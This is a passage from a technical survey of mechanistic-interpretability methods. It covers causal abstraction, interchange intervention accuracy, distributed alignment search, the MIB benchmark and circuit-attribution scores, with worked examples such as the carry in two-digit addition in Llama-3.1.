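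Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, nearly every hypothesis fits. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Nobody has a principled rule for balancing a map's complexity against its accuracy, and researchers never settled the same question about probes.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that the map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. In the pairs task, one of their hypotheses had a variable for the identity of the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the hidden vectors seemed to contain that identity. In the task about John and Mary, IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences. The high scores had also come from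 sentences held out of training, so a random test set doesn't expose this kind of overfitting.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still call every such alignment an implementation of the algorithm, in a minimal sense. The map does let a researcher control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they don't think every implementation explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. For example, if a network trained on pairs of shapes and faces has a general variable for "these two are the same", we would expect it to handle pairs of arrows too. A map that has little to do with how the network works gives no reason to expect this.

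They also stress that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty learning the maps. That was true for the hypothesis about the first object, but the other maps were easy enough to learn. The stronger part of their argument is the test on new inputs, which the alignment for unfamiliar names failed.

For now, rotations are a sensible default for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that use a vector's direction to store a symbol and its length to store the symbol's position, and no rotation can separate the two. But as of 2025, they knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly. Circular features don't contradict this, because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate the plane.

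### Swaps through inactive pathways

A rotation can give a false result too. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues warned that swapping a subspace can activate a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Suppose a network outputs its input x, which reaches the output directly. It also has a side branch with two hidden units:

h₁ = 2x, with an output weight of 0

h₂ = 0 on every input, with an output weight of 1

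The output is x + h₂, and h₂ is normally 0, so the branch contributes nothing. Let the base be x = 1 and the source be x = 4. The branch holds (2, 0) for the base and (8, 0) for the source, a difference of (6, 0). If we swap only along the direction (1, 1)/√2, we add (3, 3) to the base vector and get (5, 3). The output is then 1 + 3 = 4, as if x had come from the source. This works for every pair of inputs, so the direction has an IIA of 100% for x.

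The direction combines a unit that varies with x but has no effect and a unit that has an effect but never varies. Swapping both units in full exposes the problem, because the branch then holds (8, 0) and the output stays at 1. When swapping part of a vector has a larger effect than swapping all of it, there is reason to suspect a dormant pathway. This isn't proof, because two parts that normally cancel each other could produce the same pattern.

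Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they argued, among other things, that explanations from DAS remain useful for predicting and controlling a model. In the example, the direction does control the output perfectly, but it gives the wrong answer about where the network normally carries x. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats the dispute as resolved once researchers state whether they want to predict and control the model or to find where it normally carries a variable. Explaining how a network composes its representations requires the latter, so the objection still applies to that work.

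### Swaps outside the network's usual range

No input to that network produces the vector (5, 3), because h₂ is always 0. Swaps can easily create vectors that a network never produces, so its later layers were not trained on them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem.

Copying whole components reduces the risk because each copied value occurs on a real input, but the combination of values can still be new. For example, in the network that finds the larger of two positive numbers, we copied two units from (9, 1) while the network processed (5, 2). Its units then held a difference of 8 from the first pair and a sum of 7 from the second, which no two positive numbers have. We still counted the result against the simplified model with a yes-or-no variable. Unusual vectors can therefore lower the IIA of a simplified model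 that works in normal use, or raise the IIA of one that doesn't.

When the hypothesis implies that a real input should produce the same vector as a swap, we can run that input and compare the two vectors. For example, in the network with h = (a + b, a − b), swapping a gave (7, 3), which is the vector the network produces when a = 5 and b = 2. When no such input exists, we can measure the distance from the swapped vector to the nearest ordinary one. A large distance is a reason to recalculate IIA using only the swaps that stay close, though it isn't always harmful, because the later layers may ignore the part that differs.

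The number of units a test swaps can matter as much as which units it swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, reduced one layer of a digit classifier from 512 units to 256 and compared the smaller network with the original. For each test, he chose two images and swapped each remaining unit's value between them with a fixed probability. The best of his four reduction methods gave an IIA of 99.0% when the probability was 10%, but 68.9% when it was 50%. Vectors that take half their values from each image probably don't resemble those the classifier normally produces. An IIA is hard to interpret unless the researchers state how they chose the swaps.

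### Several explanations for one network

Even without a learned alignment map, several high-level models can fit the same network perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could search them exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed the exclusive-or of two inputs. They tested two formulas for it:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

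(A and not B) or (B and not A)

A search for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate steps found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including perfect alignments for both formulas. A second search first listed the circuits that do the task on their own, then interpreted their neurons as logical steps. It found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. In total, the network had over 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

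The median number of perfect alignments rose with network size, from 8 for hidden layers of two units to about 3,700 for layers of five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four did not reduce it further.

Exclusive-or is an extreme case because, apart from random noise, it has only four inputs, so few different swaps are available to rule an explanation out. A language task offers many more. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't help much, because there was no single simplest one.

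Too little variety in the inputs creates the same ambiguity. The post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model with two inputs, only one of which affects the output. If both inputs are always equal in the tests, a high-level model that names the wrong input as the cause still qualifies as a causal abstraction. Its predictions fail when one input is 0 and the other is 1. One commenter suggested adding the condition that the inputs are equal. The post's author agreed that the predictions would then be correct, but denied that this makes the high-level model a good explanation of the mechanism.

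Determining whether two networks work the same way may be easier than settling on one description of either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) create variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then check whether a variant's hidden vectors are more similar to its own original's or to the other network's. If the two networks share a method, both outcomes should be equally common, which gives a score of 1. If variants always resemble their own original more, the score is 0.

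On the task about John and Mary, the average similarity score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. The comparison also has weaknesses, because it requires a circuit for each network and measures similarity by how well a linear function turns one set of vectors into the other.

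### What a partial fit can mean

Many hypotheses about large models fit only partly, and an IIA of 70% can arise in very different ways. The high-level model may hold exactly for some inputs and fail for the rest. If swaps succeed only when it holds for both inputs, it must hold for about 84% of inputs, since 0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7. Alternatively, the site may hold only one ingredient of the variable. The site may even have no effect on the answer, if 70% of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged according to the high-level model.

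To find out which of these is the case, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort the inputs into groups, or buckets:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate site for the variable, for example with DAS.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
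4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The third step is like the search for consistent subsets in the 2021 BERT experiment, but it allows a few failed pairs. The fourth step tests whether the buckets reflect a real difference between inputs or just chance in the sample.

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to calculate (o1 and o2) or o3, where each term is a comparison between two tokens. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a site for the final answer with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups. In one, o1 and o2 were never both true, so the answer depended only on o3. In the other, both were always true.

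We would expect this if the site holds o3 alone. When o3 is true on the source input, both the network and the high-level model output "true" after the swap. When o3 is false, they agree only if "o1 and o2" has the same value on both inputs, which happens 62.5% of the time. Since o3 is true half the time, the IIA would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 81%, close to the measured value.

The researchers therefore added a variable for "o1 and o2" and found a site where its IIA was nearly perfect. They then repeated the procedure at an earlier site and were able to separate o1 from o2. The network apparently combines o1 with o2 first, then combines the result with o3. The researchers could not have determined this order from the network's behaviour alone, because (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3) always gives the same answers as (o1 and o2) or o3.

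They also applied the method to Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, using prompts that contain ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and a question about one of them. According to the hypothesis, the model remembers the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the answer. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of the pairs. The group where the hypothesis worked was mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one. On new inputs, IIA was 90% in the group selected by a rule based on these positions and 98% in the group selected by a classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier work had already found that the hypothesis fails for the middle positions, so this result is a good check on the method but not a new discovery about the model.

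IIA within a bucket can be high even where the hypothesis is wrong. In the logic task, the answer is always "true" when o1 and o2 are both true. No swap within that bucket should change the answer, so a site with no effect would score 100%. The same problem arises in an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, in which Li and colleagues tried to separate the language of a city from its country, continent and time zone. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, where swapping the language should change nothing. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the subspace doesn't represent language in general, and the 98% is no evidence that it represents English or Spanish either. Within each bucket, one should look separately at the swaps that should change the answer.

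If different hypotheses hold in different buckets, researchers can combine them into one high-level model that classifies the input and then applies the matching rule. For Gemma, this model would use the position for statements near the ends of the list and something else for those in the middle. The combined model must also predict what happens when the base and source come from different buckets, which is its most demanding test. Each added rule makes a good fit easier to achieve, and with enough rules the model becomes a list of cases. Each rule should therefore also predict the results for inputs that weren't used to find it.

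### How many swaps are enough

Researchers can test only a sample of swaps, so the IIA they report is an estimate. Asiaee shows how to attach a guarantee to it. If one draws n swaps independently and fixes n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true IIA is no further from the measured one than

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), a margin of 5 percentage points requires 738 swaps, and a margin of 1 point requires 18,445. Feucht and colleagues used 512 test pairs for each arithmetic task, which gives a margin of 6 points.

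This formula doesn't apply if a researcher watches the results come in and stops when they look good. A confidence sequence remains valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ among all possible stopping points, assigning 6δ/(π²n²) to stopping after n swaps. For 512 swaps, this increases the margin from 6 points to about 13.

A tighter version works like a series of bets. For each possible value m of the true IIA, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the coming results will be above or below m. If m is the true value, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. We can therefore rule out every m for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. When nearly all swaps succeed, this soon happens for low values of m. For the reduced digit classifier, with a swap probability of 10%,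 the betting version needed 64 tests to establish an IIA of at least 90%, while the simpler sequence needed 1,141.

In simulations, the betting intervals contained the true value between 93% and 100% of the time. Asiaee describes this as at or above the intended level. If that level was 95%, as in his other experiments, 93% is slightly below it, although with 500 runs per setting this could be chance.

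Trying many sites and reporting the best one also makes a result look better than it is. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of sites. With 100 sites, this raises the number of swaps needed for a margin of 5 points only from 738 to 1,659 per site. Researchers may also concentrate on swaps they expect to fail, provided they reweight the results. If they test one kind of swap three times as often as planned, each result of that kind should count a third as much. Asiaee found this more useful for discovering failures than for confirming a high IIA, which took roughly twice as many tests with this method.

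These guarantees cover how high the IIA is, not what it means. Pythia models with random weights would pass easily, because their IIA really is close to 100% with a powerful alignment map.

### Controls

Each of these controls can expose a different kind of false result:

- Train the same kind of alignment map on a copy of the network with random weights, and judge the real IIA against that score, as in the Alpaca experiment. A related control keeps the trained network but gives the map arbitrary targets, which measures how much the map can memorise.
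- Test rival high-level models that also give the right answers, especially on swaps for which the rivals predict different outputs.
- Hold out whole kinds of input, such as names, numbers or sentence patterns, instead of random examples. If the hypothesis describes a general method, it should also predict the results on a variant of the task, such as prices in another currency.
- Start with the simplest alignment map, which selects individual neurons, and move on to rotations and then to non-linear maps only if necessary. Give the IIA at each level for both the trained and the random network. A simple map that works only after training is much better evidence than a complex one that works on both.
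- Swap the entire vector at the site as well as the chosen subspace, and compare the swapped vectors with those from ordinary inputs.
- Give a separate IIA for swaps that should change the answer, and state how many swaps and sites the search covered.

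## Choosing between the methods and combining them

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests attribution and causal abstraction on the same models and largely the same tasks. It has one track for circuits and one for variables. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the questions correctly.

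Both tracks include the sentences about John and Mary, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The variable track adds RAVEL, a dataset about the country, continent and language of cities. MIB also has a private test set, which for the John and Mary task uses names that don't occur in the public training and test sets.

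### Scores for circuits

A circuit's faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that it preserves, depends on how many of the model's edges it keeps. MIB therefore tests nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, and plots faithfulness against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

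Suppose a circuit's faithfulness is 0.5 over the lower half of the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the upper half. The CPR is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, the same as for a perfect match. The CMD is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, because faithfulness is 0.5 below 1 in the lower half and 0.5 above 1 in the upper half.

Faithfulness rises above 1 when a circuit leaves out components that make the correct answer less likely. On the sentences about John and Mary, EAP-IG, which averages edge gradients over blends of two inputs, has a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma-2. Its circuits favor the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does, so they describe the model poorly. Arad and colleagues explain that CPR is more useful for finding circuits that perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes. CMD is therefore the better measure to start with when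 studying composition.

Averaging the private-set scores that Arad and colleagues list for eleven combinations of model and task gives:

| Method | Average CMD (0 is best) | Average CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending whole inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, moving each component's own value | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| EAP with source inputs | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP with average values instead of source inputs | 0.19 | 0.47 |
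| Random edges | 0.72 | not listed |

EAP-IG does best overall, but its lead over plain EAP is small on CMD and large on CPR. For CMD, the choice between source inputs and averages in EAP matters more than the use of integrated gradients. Part of the difference between source inputs and averages comes from the test, which always takes the values of edges outside a circuit from a source input.

CMD also seems insensitive to how well the smallest circuits perform. Random edges score close to 0.75 in most columns, which is the area for a circuit that does nothing until it contains half the edges and then improves linearly up to the full model. This suggests that the score gives equal weight to equal shares of the edges. If so, circuits with less than 1% of the edges, the only ones a person could hope to read, contribute about 1% of the range. The smallest circuit could then fail completely without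 changing the score, which MIB rounds to two decimals.

### Scores for variables

An entry in the variable track consists of an alignment map, its inverse, and the coordinates that are supposed to hold a variable. MIB scores it by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For addition, the variable is the carry, as in the method children learn at school. With t₁ and t₂ for the tens digits of the two numbers and o₁ and o₂ for their last digits, the high-level model is

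carry = 1 if o₁ + o₂ is at least 10, otherwise 0

answer = 10 × (t₁ + t₂ + carry) + the last digit of (o₁ + o₂)

Let the base input be 17 + 25, which has a carry of 1 because 7 + 5 = 12, and let the source input be 30 + 47, which has a carry of 0. If we copy only the carry from the source, the high-level model gives 10 × (1 + 2 + 0) + 2 = 32. An entry passes this test only if the network also outputs 32, even though the correct sums are 42 for the base and 77 for the source.

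These are the scores for Llama-3.1, in percent. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| What the researcher swaps | Country of a city | Position of the right option | Letter of the right option | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (DAS) | 58 (64) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 53 (59) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) |
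| Selected principal components | 48 (54) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 50 (57) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) |
| The whole vector | 47 (53) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) |

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation by gradient descent, has the highest average over layers among MIB's own methods in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and variable that Arad and colleagues report. The exception is the carry variable in Gemma-2, where DAS scores 31% and selected neurons score 33%.

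Mueller and colleagues found no evidence that sparse-autoencoder features are better places to look for a variable than plain neurons. The features' average score over layers is lower in all twelve cases where both have a score, and at the best layer they are ahead in only three cases, by one point each. People may still prefer them because they are easier to label.

The last row of the table helps interpret the others. For the correct option's letter, swapping the whole vector at the best layer works every time, so the 100% for DAS doesn't show that it found anything more specific. For the option's position, swapping the whole vector works 68% of the time and DAS works 91% of the time, so here DAS has separated the variable from other information in the same vector.

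### A faithful circuit and a poor account of the carry

For arithmetic in Llama-3.1, the CMD of EAP-IG's circuits rounds to 0.00, an almost perfect score, while the carry reaches at most 65% IIA. CMD and IIA measure different properties of the network on different scales, so these results don't show that attribution works on arithmetic and causal abstraction doesn't.

The circuit test compares average logit differences between two answers, such as 42 and 77. A circuit passes if it favors 42 over 77 as strongly as the full model does. The network never has to produce 32. IIA counts exact matches to the predicted answer, one pair of inputs at a time, and that answer may be one the model would never give on either input. Arithmetic CMD also averages over additions and subtractions, whereas the carry score covers only additions.

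The two scales also have different baselines. Random edges get a CMD of about 0.75. For the carry, a site with no effect on the answer would pass every test where both problems have the same carry. If the last digits were random, 45% of problems would have a carry of 1, so two problems would have the same carry in 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of cases. The share may be different in MIB's fixed set of pairs, but a score of 65% is probably much further from success than it sounds.

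A researcher can find the right components and still be wrong about how they work together. For example, the circuit made up of u1 and u2 in the adding network is perfectly faithful whichever sums we think the two units hold.

Llama-3.1 may not use a carry, since the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found operate very differently from column addition. But the low score doesn't rule out a carry. The network could store it somewhere MIB's methods don't search, or in a form that no rotation can isolate. The 65% is evidence against one proposed variable at the sites tested, and the circuit is still a good guide to where the variable the network actually uses might be.

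### What the 2025 competition added

The BlackboxNLP shared task used MIB for an open competition. Three teams entered eight methods for circuits, and one team entered two for variables.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, keep EAP-IG's scores but select edges differently. An edge's score can be positive on some samples of a task and negative on others, so they recalculate the scores on many random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and drop edges whose sign isn't consistent. They fill a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that have the highest positive scores, and the rest with those that have the largest absolute scores. They also replace the greedy search with integer linear programming, which optimises the whole selection at once.

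On CMD, this entry is better than EAP-IG in three of nine cases, equal in three and worse in three. Arad and colleagues describe its CMD as especially strong, but these results are more mixed. One of the cases where it is worse is multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where its CMD is 0.45 and EAP-IG's is 0.14. That task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few for resampling to help. On CPR, the entry beats EAP-IG in seven of nine cases.

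In a second paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine methods. Their best entry averages the edge scores of EAP, two kinds of EAP-IG, and a mask trained by gradient descent starting from EAP-IG's scores. On three combinations of small models and tasks, the average CPR rose from 1.59 to 1.83. They also claim the lowest CMD, but their average of 0.03 ties with the baseline in their own comparison. The gain is therefore mainly in finding circuits that perform well, and there is little evidence on whether the circuits resemble the model more closely.

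A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the sentences about John and Mary, this worked well for GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.02, but badly for Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.57.

The entries for variables add a non-linear step to DAS. One passes the features through tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and the other also passes them through a small MLP. In Llama-3.1, the best-layer IIA for a city's country rose from 64% to 79% with tanh alone and to 78% with the MLP added. For the city's language, it rose from 70% to 79% with either entry. On the carry, the tanh-only entry scored 65%, the same as DAS. The team didn't submit the MLP entry for that variable.

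Arad and colleagues warn that such gains may not reveal anything about the network, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a non-linear map can learn a variable the network doesn't have. But the simpler entry did about as well as the more flexible one, so flexibility alone probably doesn't explain the gain here. Arad and colleagues also write that the MLP is active only during training. If the final test swaps coordinates of an ordinary rotation, the higher score would mean that standard DAS training had missed a better rotation. Running the same training on a copy of Llama-3.1 with random weights would help show whether the gain depends on what the network has learned, and Arad and colleagues also call for more controls.

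Researchers have continued to use the benchmark since the competition, and its leaderboard stayed open. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) runs relevance patching on the circuit track for Llama-3.1, replacing the gradients in MIB's own methods with relevance patching's rules. One of the paper's baselines uses integrated gradients to score whole components instead of edges, and its CMD averages 0.41 over five tasks, while EAP-IG's competition scores average about 0.10 on the same tasks. This difference is another argument for scoring edges, because selecting a component brings in all its outgoing edges, including unneeded ones.

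### What the methods cost

Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them, and the gradient methods avoid nearly all this work:

| Method | Passes for one pair of inputs in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | about 32,500 forward |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG with five blends | about 7 forward, 5 backward |

For 1,000 pairs, exact patching takes over 32 million passes and EAP-IG takes about 12,000. The extra passes don't guarantee a better circuit. In the three cases where Arad and colleagues list exact patching, its average CPR is 1.45, compared with 1.55 for EAP-IG. Even an exact score for one edge doesn't measure the combined effect of several edges.

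Training masks takes more compute than EAP-IG and less than exact patching. For GPT-2 small, Mondorf and colleagues trained their masks for 1,000 steps with 20 examples per step. They also had to tune ten settings for each model and task.

Tests of causal abstraction take a lot of compute for a different reason. Every additional variable, site and pair of inputs multiplies the number of swaps. The 154 experiments that Geiger and colleagues ran on BERT took about 177 hours, while their probes took about 40 hours (eight training settings at roughly 5 hours each).

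DAS also requires training at every site. In Feucht and colleagues' study, which used two sites in each of Llama's 32 layers, one pass over a task's training pairs takes about 229,000 patched runs per variable. This covers only the last token of the prompt.

A shortlist can therefore save a lot of time. If scores had narrowed the BERT search from 11 layers to two, the experiments would have taken about 32 hours. Chang and colleagues' saving in Gemma-2 was even larger.

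### What people have to supply

An attribution method needs a behaviour, a measure and some inputs to compare. Causal abstraction also needs a hypothesis, in the form of a high-level model, before the first swap. Geiger and colleagues suggest adapting such models from linguistics and cognitive science. Their own hypothesis took little effort because they took it from the program that had labelled their dataset. No such program exists for most things that people ask a language model to do, such as summarising a contract.

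Attribution mostly postpones this work. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), methods such as EAP-IG increasingly automate the search for a circuit, but explaining what its parts do still largely takes human analysis. The paper proposes what it describes as the first benchmark for AI agents that attempt this explanation. Interpreting attribution graphs also depends largely on human analysis.

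### When scores are enough

Scores are enough if nobody needs to know what information a component carries. For example, one can use them to remove attention heads without harming a model's answers, as Butler and colleagues did, or to check whether further training has moved a behaviour to other parts of the network.

Stopping also makes sense if nobody can think of two high-level models that predict different results for some swap, since the IIA of a single hypothesis is hard to interpret. The same is true if exact patching shows that the influence is spread thinly over hundreds of components, because there is no short list of sites to test and DAS at any one component is likely to find only a fragment.

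Scores are not enough to establish claims such as "the model works out the carry first", because a circuit can be faithful whether or not the claim is true.

### The carry from start to finish

Two-digit addition in Llama-3.1 shows how the methods can work together. The first step is to find the sites that matter, and the source input determines which ones appear. For the base input 17 + 25, a good source is 11 + 21, because it has the same tens digits and its answer, 32, also ends in 2, but it has no carry. If the measure is the logit of 42 minus the logit of 32, EAP-IG should give low scores to components that only read the tens digits or only write the last digit of the answer.

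The next step is to check these estimates as Kramár and colleagues recommend, by patching the highest-scoring components and then random groups of the rest.

Now one needs rival hypotheses about what each site holds. The source 11 + 21 is of little use here. Copying the carry from it gives 32, copying the sum of the two last digits also gives 32, and so does copying the whole answer. The source 30 + 47 is much better:

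| What the site might hold | Value for 17 + 25 | Value for 30 + 47 | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing that affects the answer | | | 42 |
| the carry | 1 | 0 | 32 |
| the last digit of the answer | 2 | 7 | 47 |
| the sum of the two last digits | 12 | 7 | 37 |
| the whole sum | 42 | 77 | 77 |

Every hypothesis predicts a different number, so even a wrong answer is informative. If Llama outputs 77 after a swap at some site, the addition is already complete there, and the search for the carry has to move to earlier layers. If it outputs 37, the site holds something from which the network could still calculate the carry. One pair proves little, since a wrong hypothesis can predict the right number by chance, but a few hundred pairs will show which hypothesis most often predicts the output.

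We should first swap whole vectors and selected neurons at the shortlisted sites, and use DAS only if these swaps leave variables mixed together. DAS learns from the answers that the hypothesis predicts, so if we train it to produce 32, it may find a direction that produces 32 even in a network without a carry. We should therefore train DAS separately for each rival hypothesis, with the same number of dimensions and pairs, and then compare their IIA on held-out problems, such as all those containing a 7. The usual controls for a learned alignment also apply.

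IIA can also be low because the shortlist omits redundant parts. If two heads both record the carry and either one is enough, copying one head's activation from 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 leaves the answer at 42, because the other head still supplies the carry. EAP-IG may give both heads low scores for the same reason. Copying both activations changes the answer to 32. Copying either head's activation from 17 + 25 into the run on 30 + 47 raises the answer from 77 to 87.

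For this reason, a cutoff that gives the best circuit may not give the best shortlist. Nikankin and colleagues drop edges whose scores change sign between samples, and this often improves the circuit. But an edge that scores +2 on half of the problems and −2 on the other half affects every answer, even though its average score is 0. Its sign depends on the problem, which suggests that it carries a variable. To find sites for causal abstraction, it is better to rank edges by average absolute score as well as by average score, and keep those near the top of either list.

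The write-up should give the IIA of every model compared, not only the winner. It should also say which inputs the winning model covers and which components of the circuit it leaves unexplained. If a hypothesis accounts for three heads in a 40-component circuit, the roles of the other 37 components have yet to be described.

### Which method for which question

| Question | Method | Requirements | Typical failure |
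|---|---|---|---|
| How much did each input contribute to this output? | Integrated gradients or Shapley values | a baseline, and gradients or many runs | People take the scores as predictions of what changing an input would do |
| Which inputs does the network combine in a way that goes beyond adding? | Interaction scores | second derivatives or thousands of runs | The number of groups grows too fast, and purely additive composition scores 0 |
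| Which components and connections matter for a task? | EAP-IG, followed by exact patching of the top scores | weights, a measure, and pairs of inputs | Components with a backup score close to 0 |
| What steps led to this answer on this prompt? | Attribution graph | a trained transcoder, and hours of labelling | The replacement model takes a shortcut that the original doesn't |
| Does this site hold a particular variable? | Interchange interventions, with DAS if several variables share the same neurons | a high-level model, and pairs for which the swap changes the answer | The alignment map learns the variable itself or activates a dormant pathway |
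| Which of several procedures does the network use? | Interchange interventions on pairs for which the procedures predict different answers | at least two high-level models that solve the task | Several models fit, or nobody has proposed the right one |
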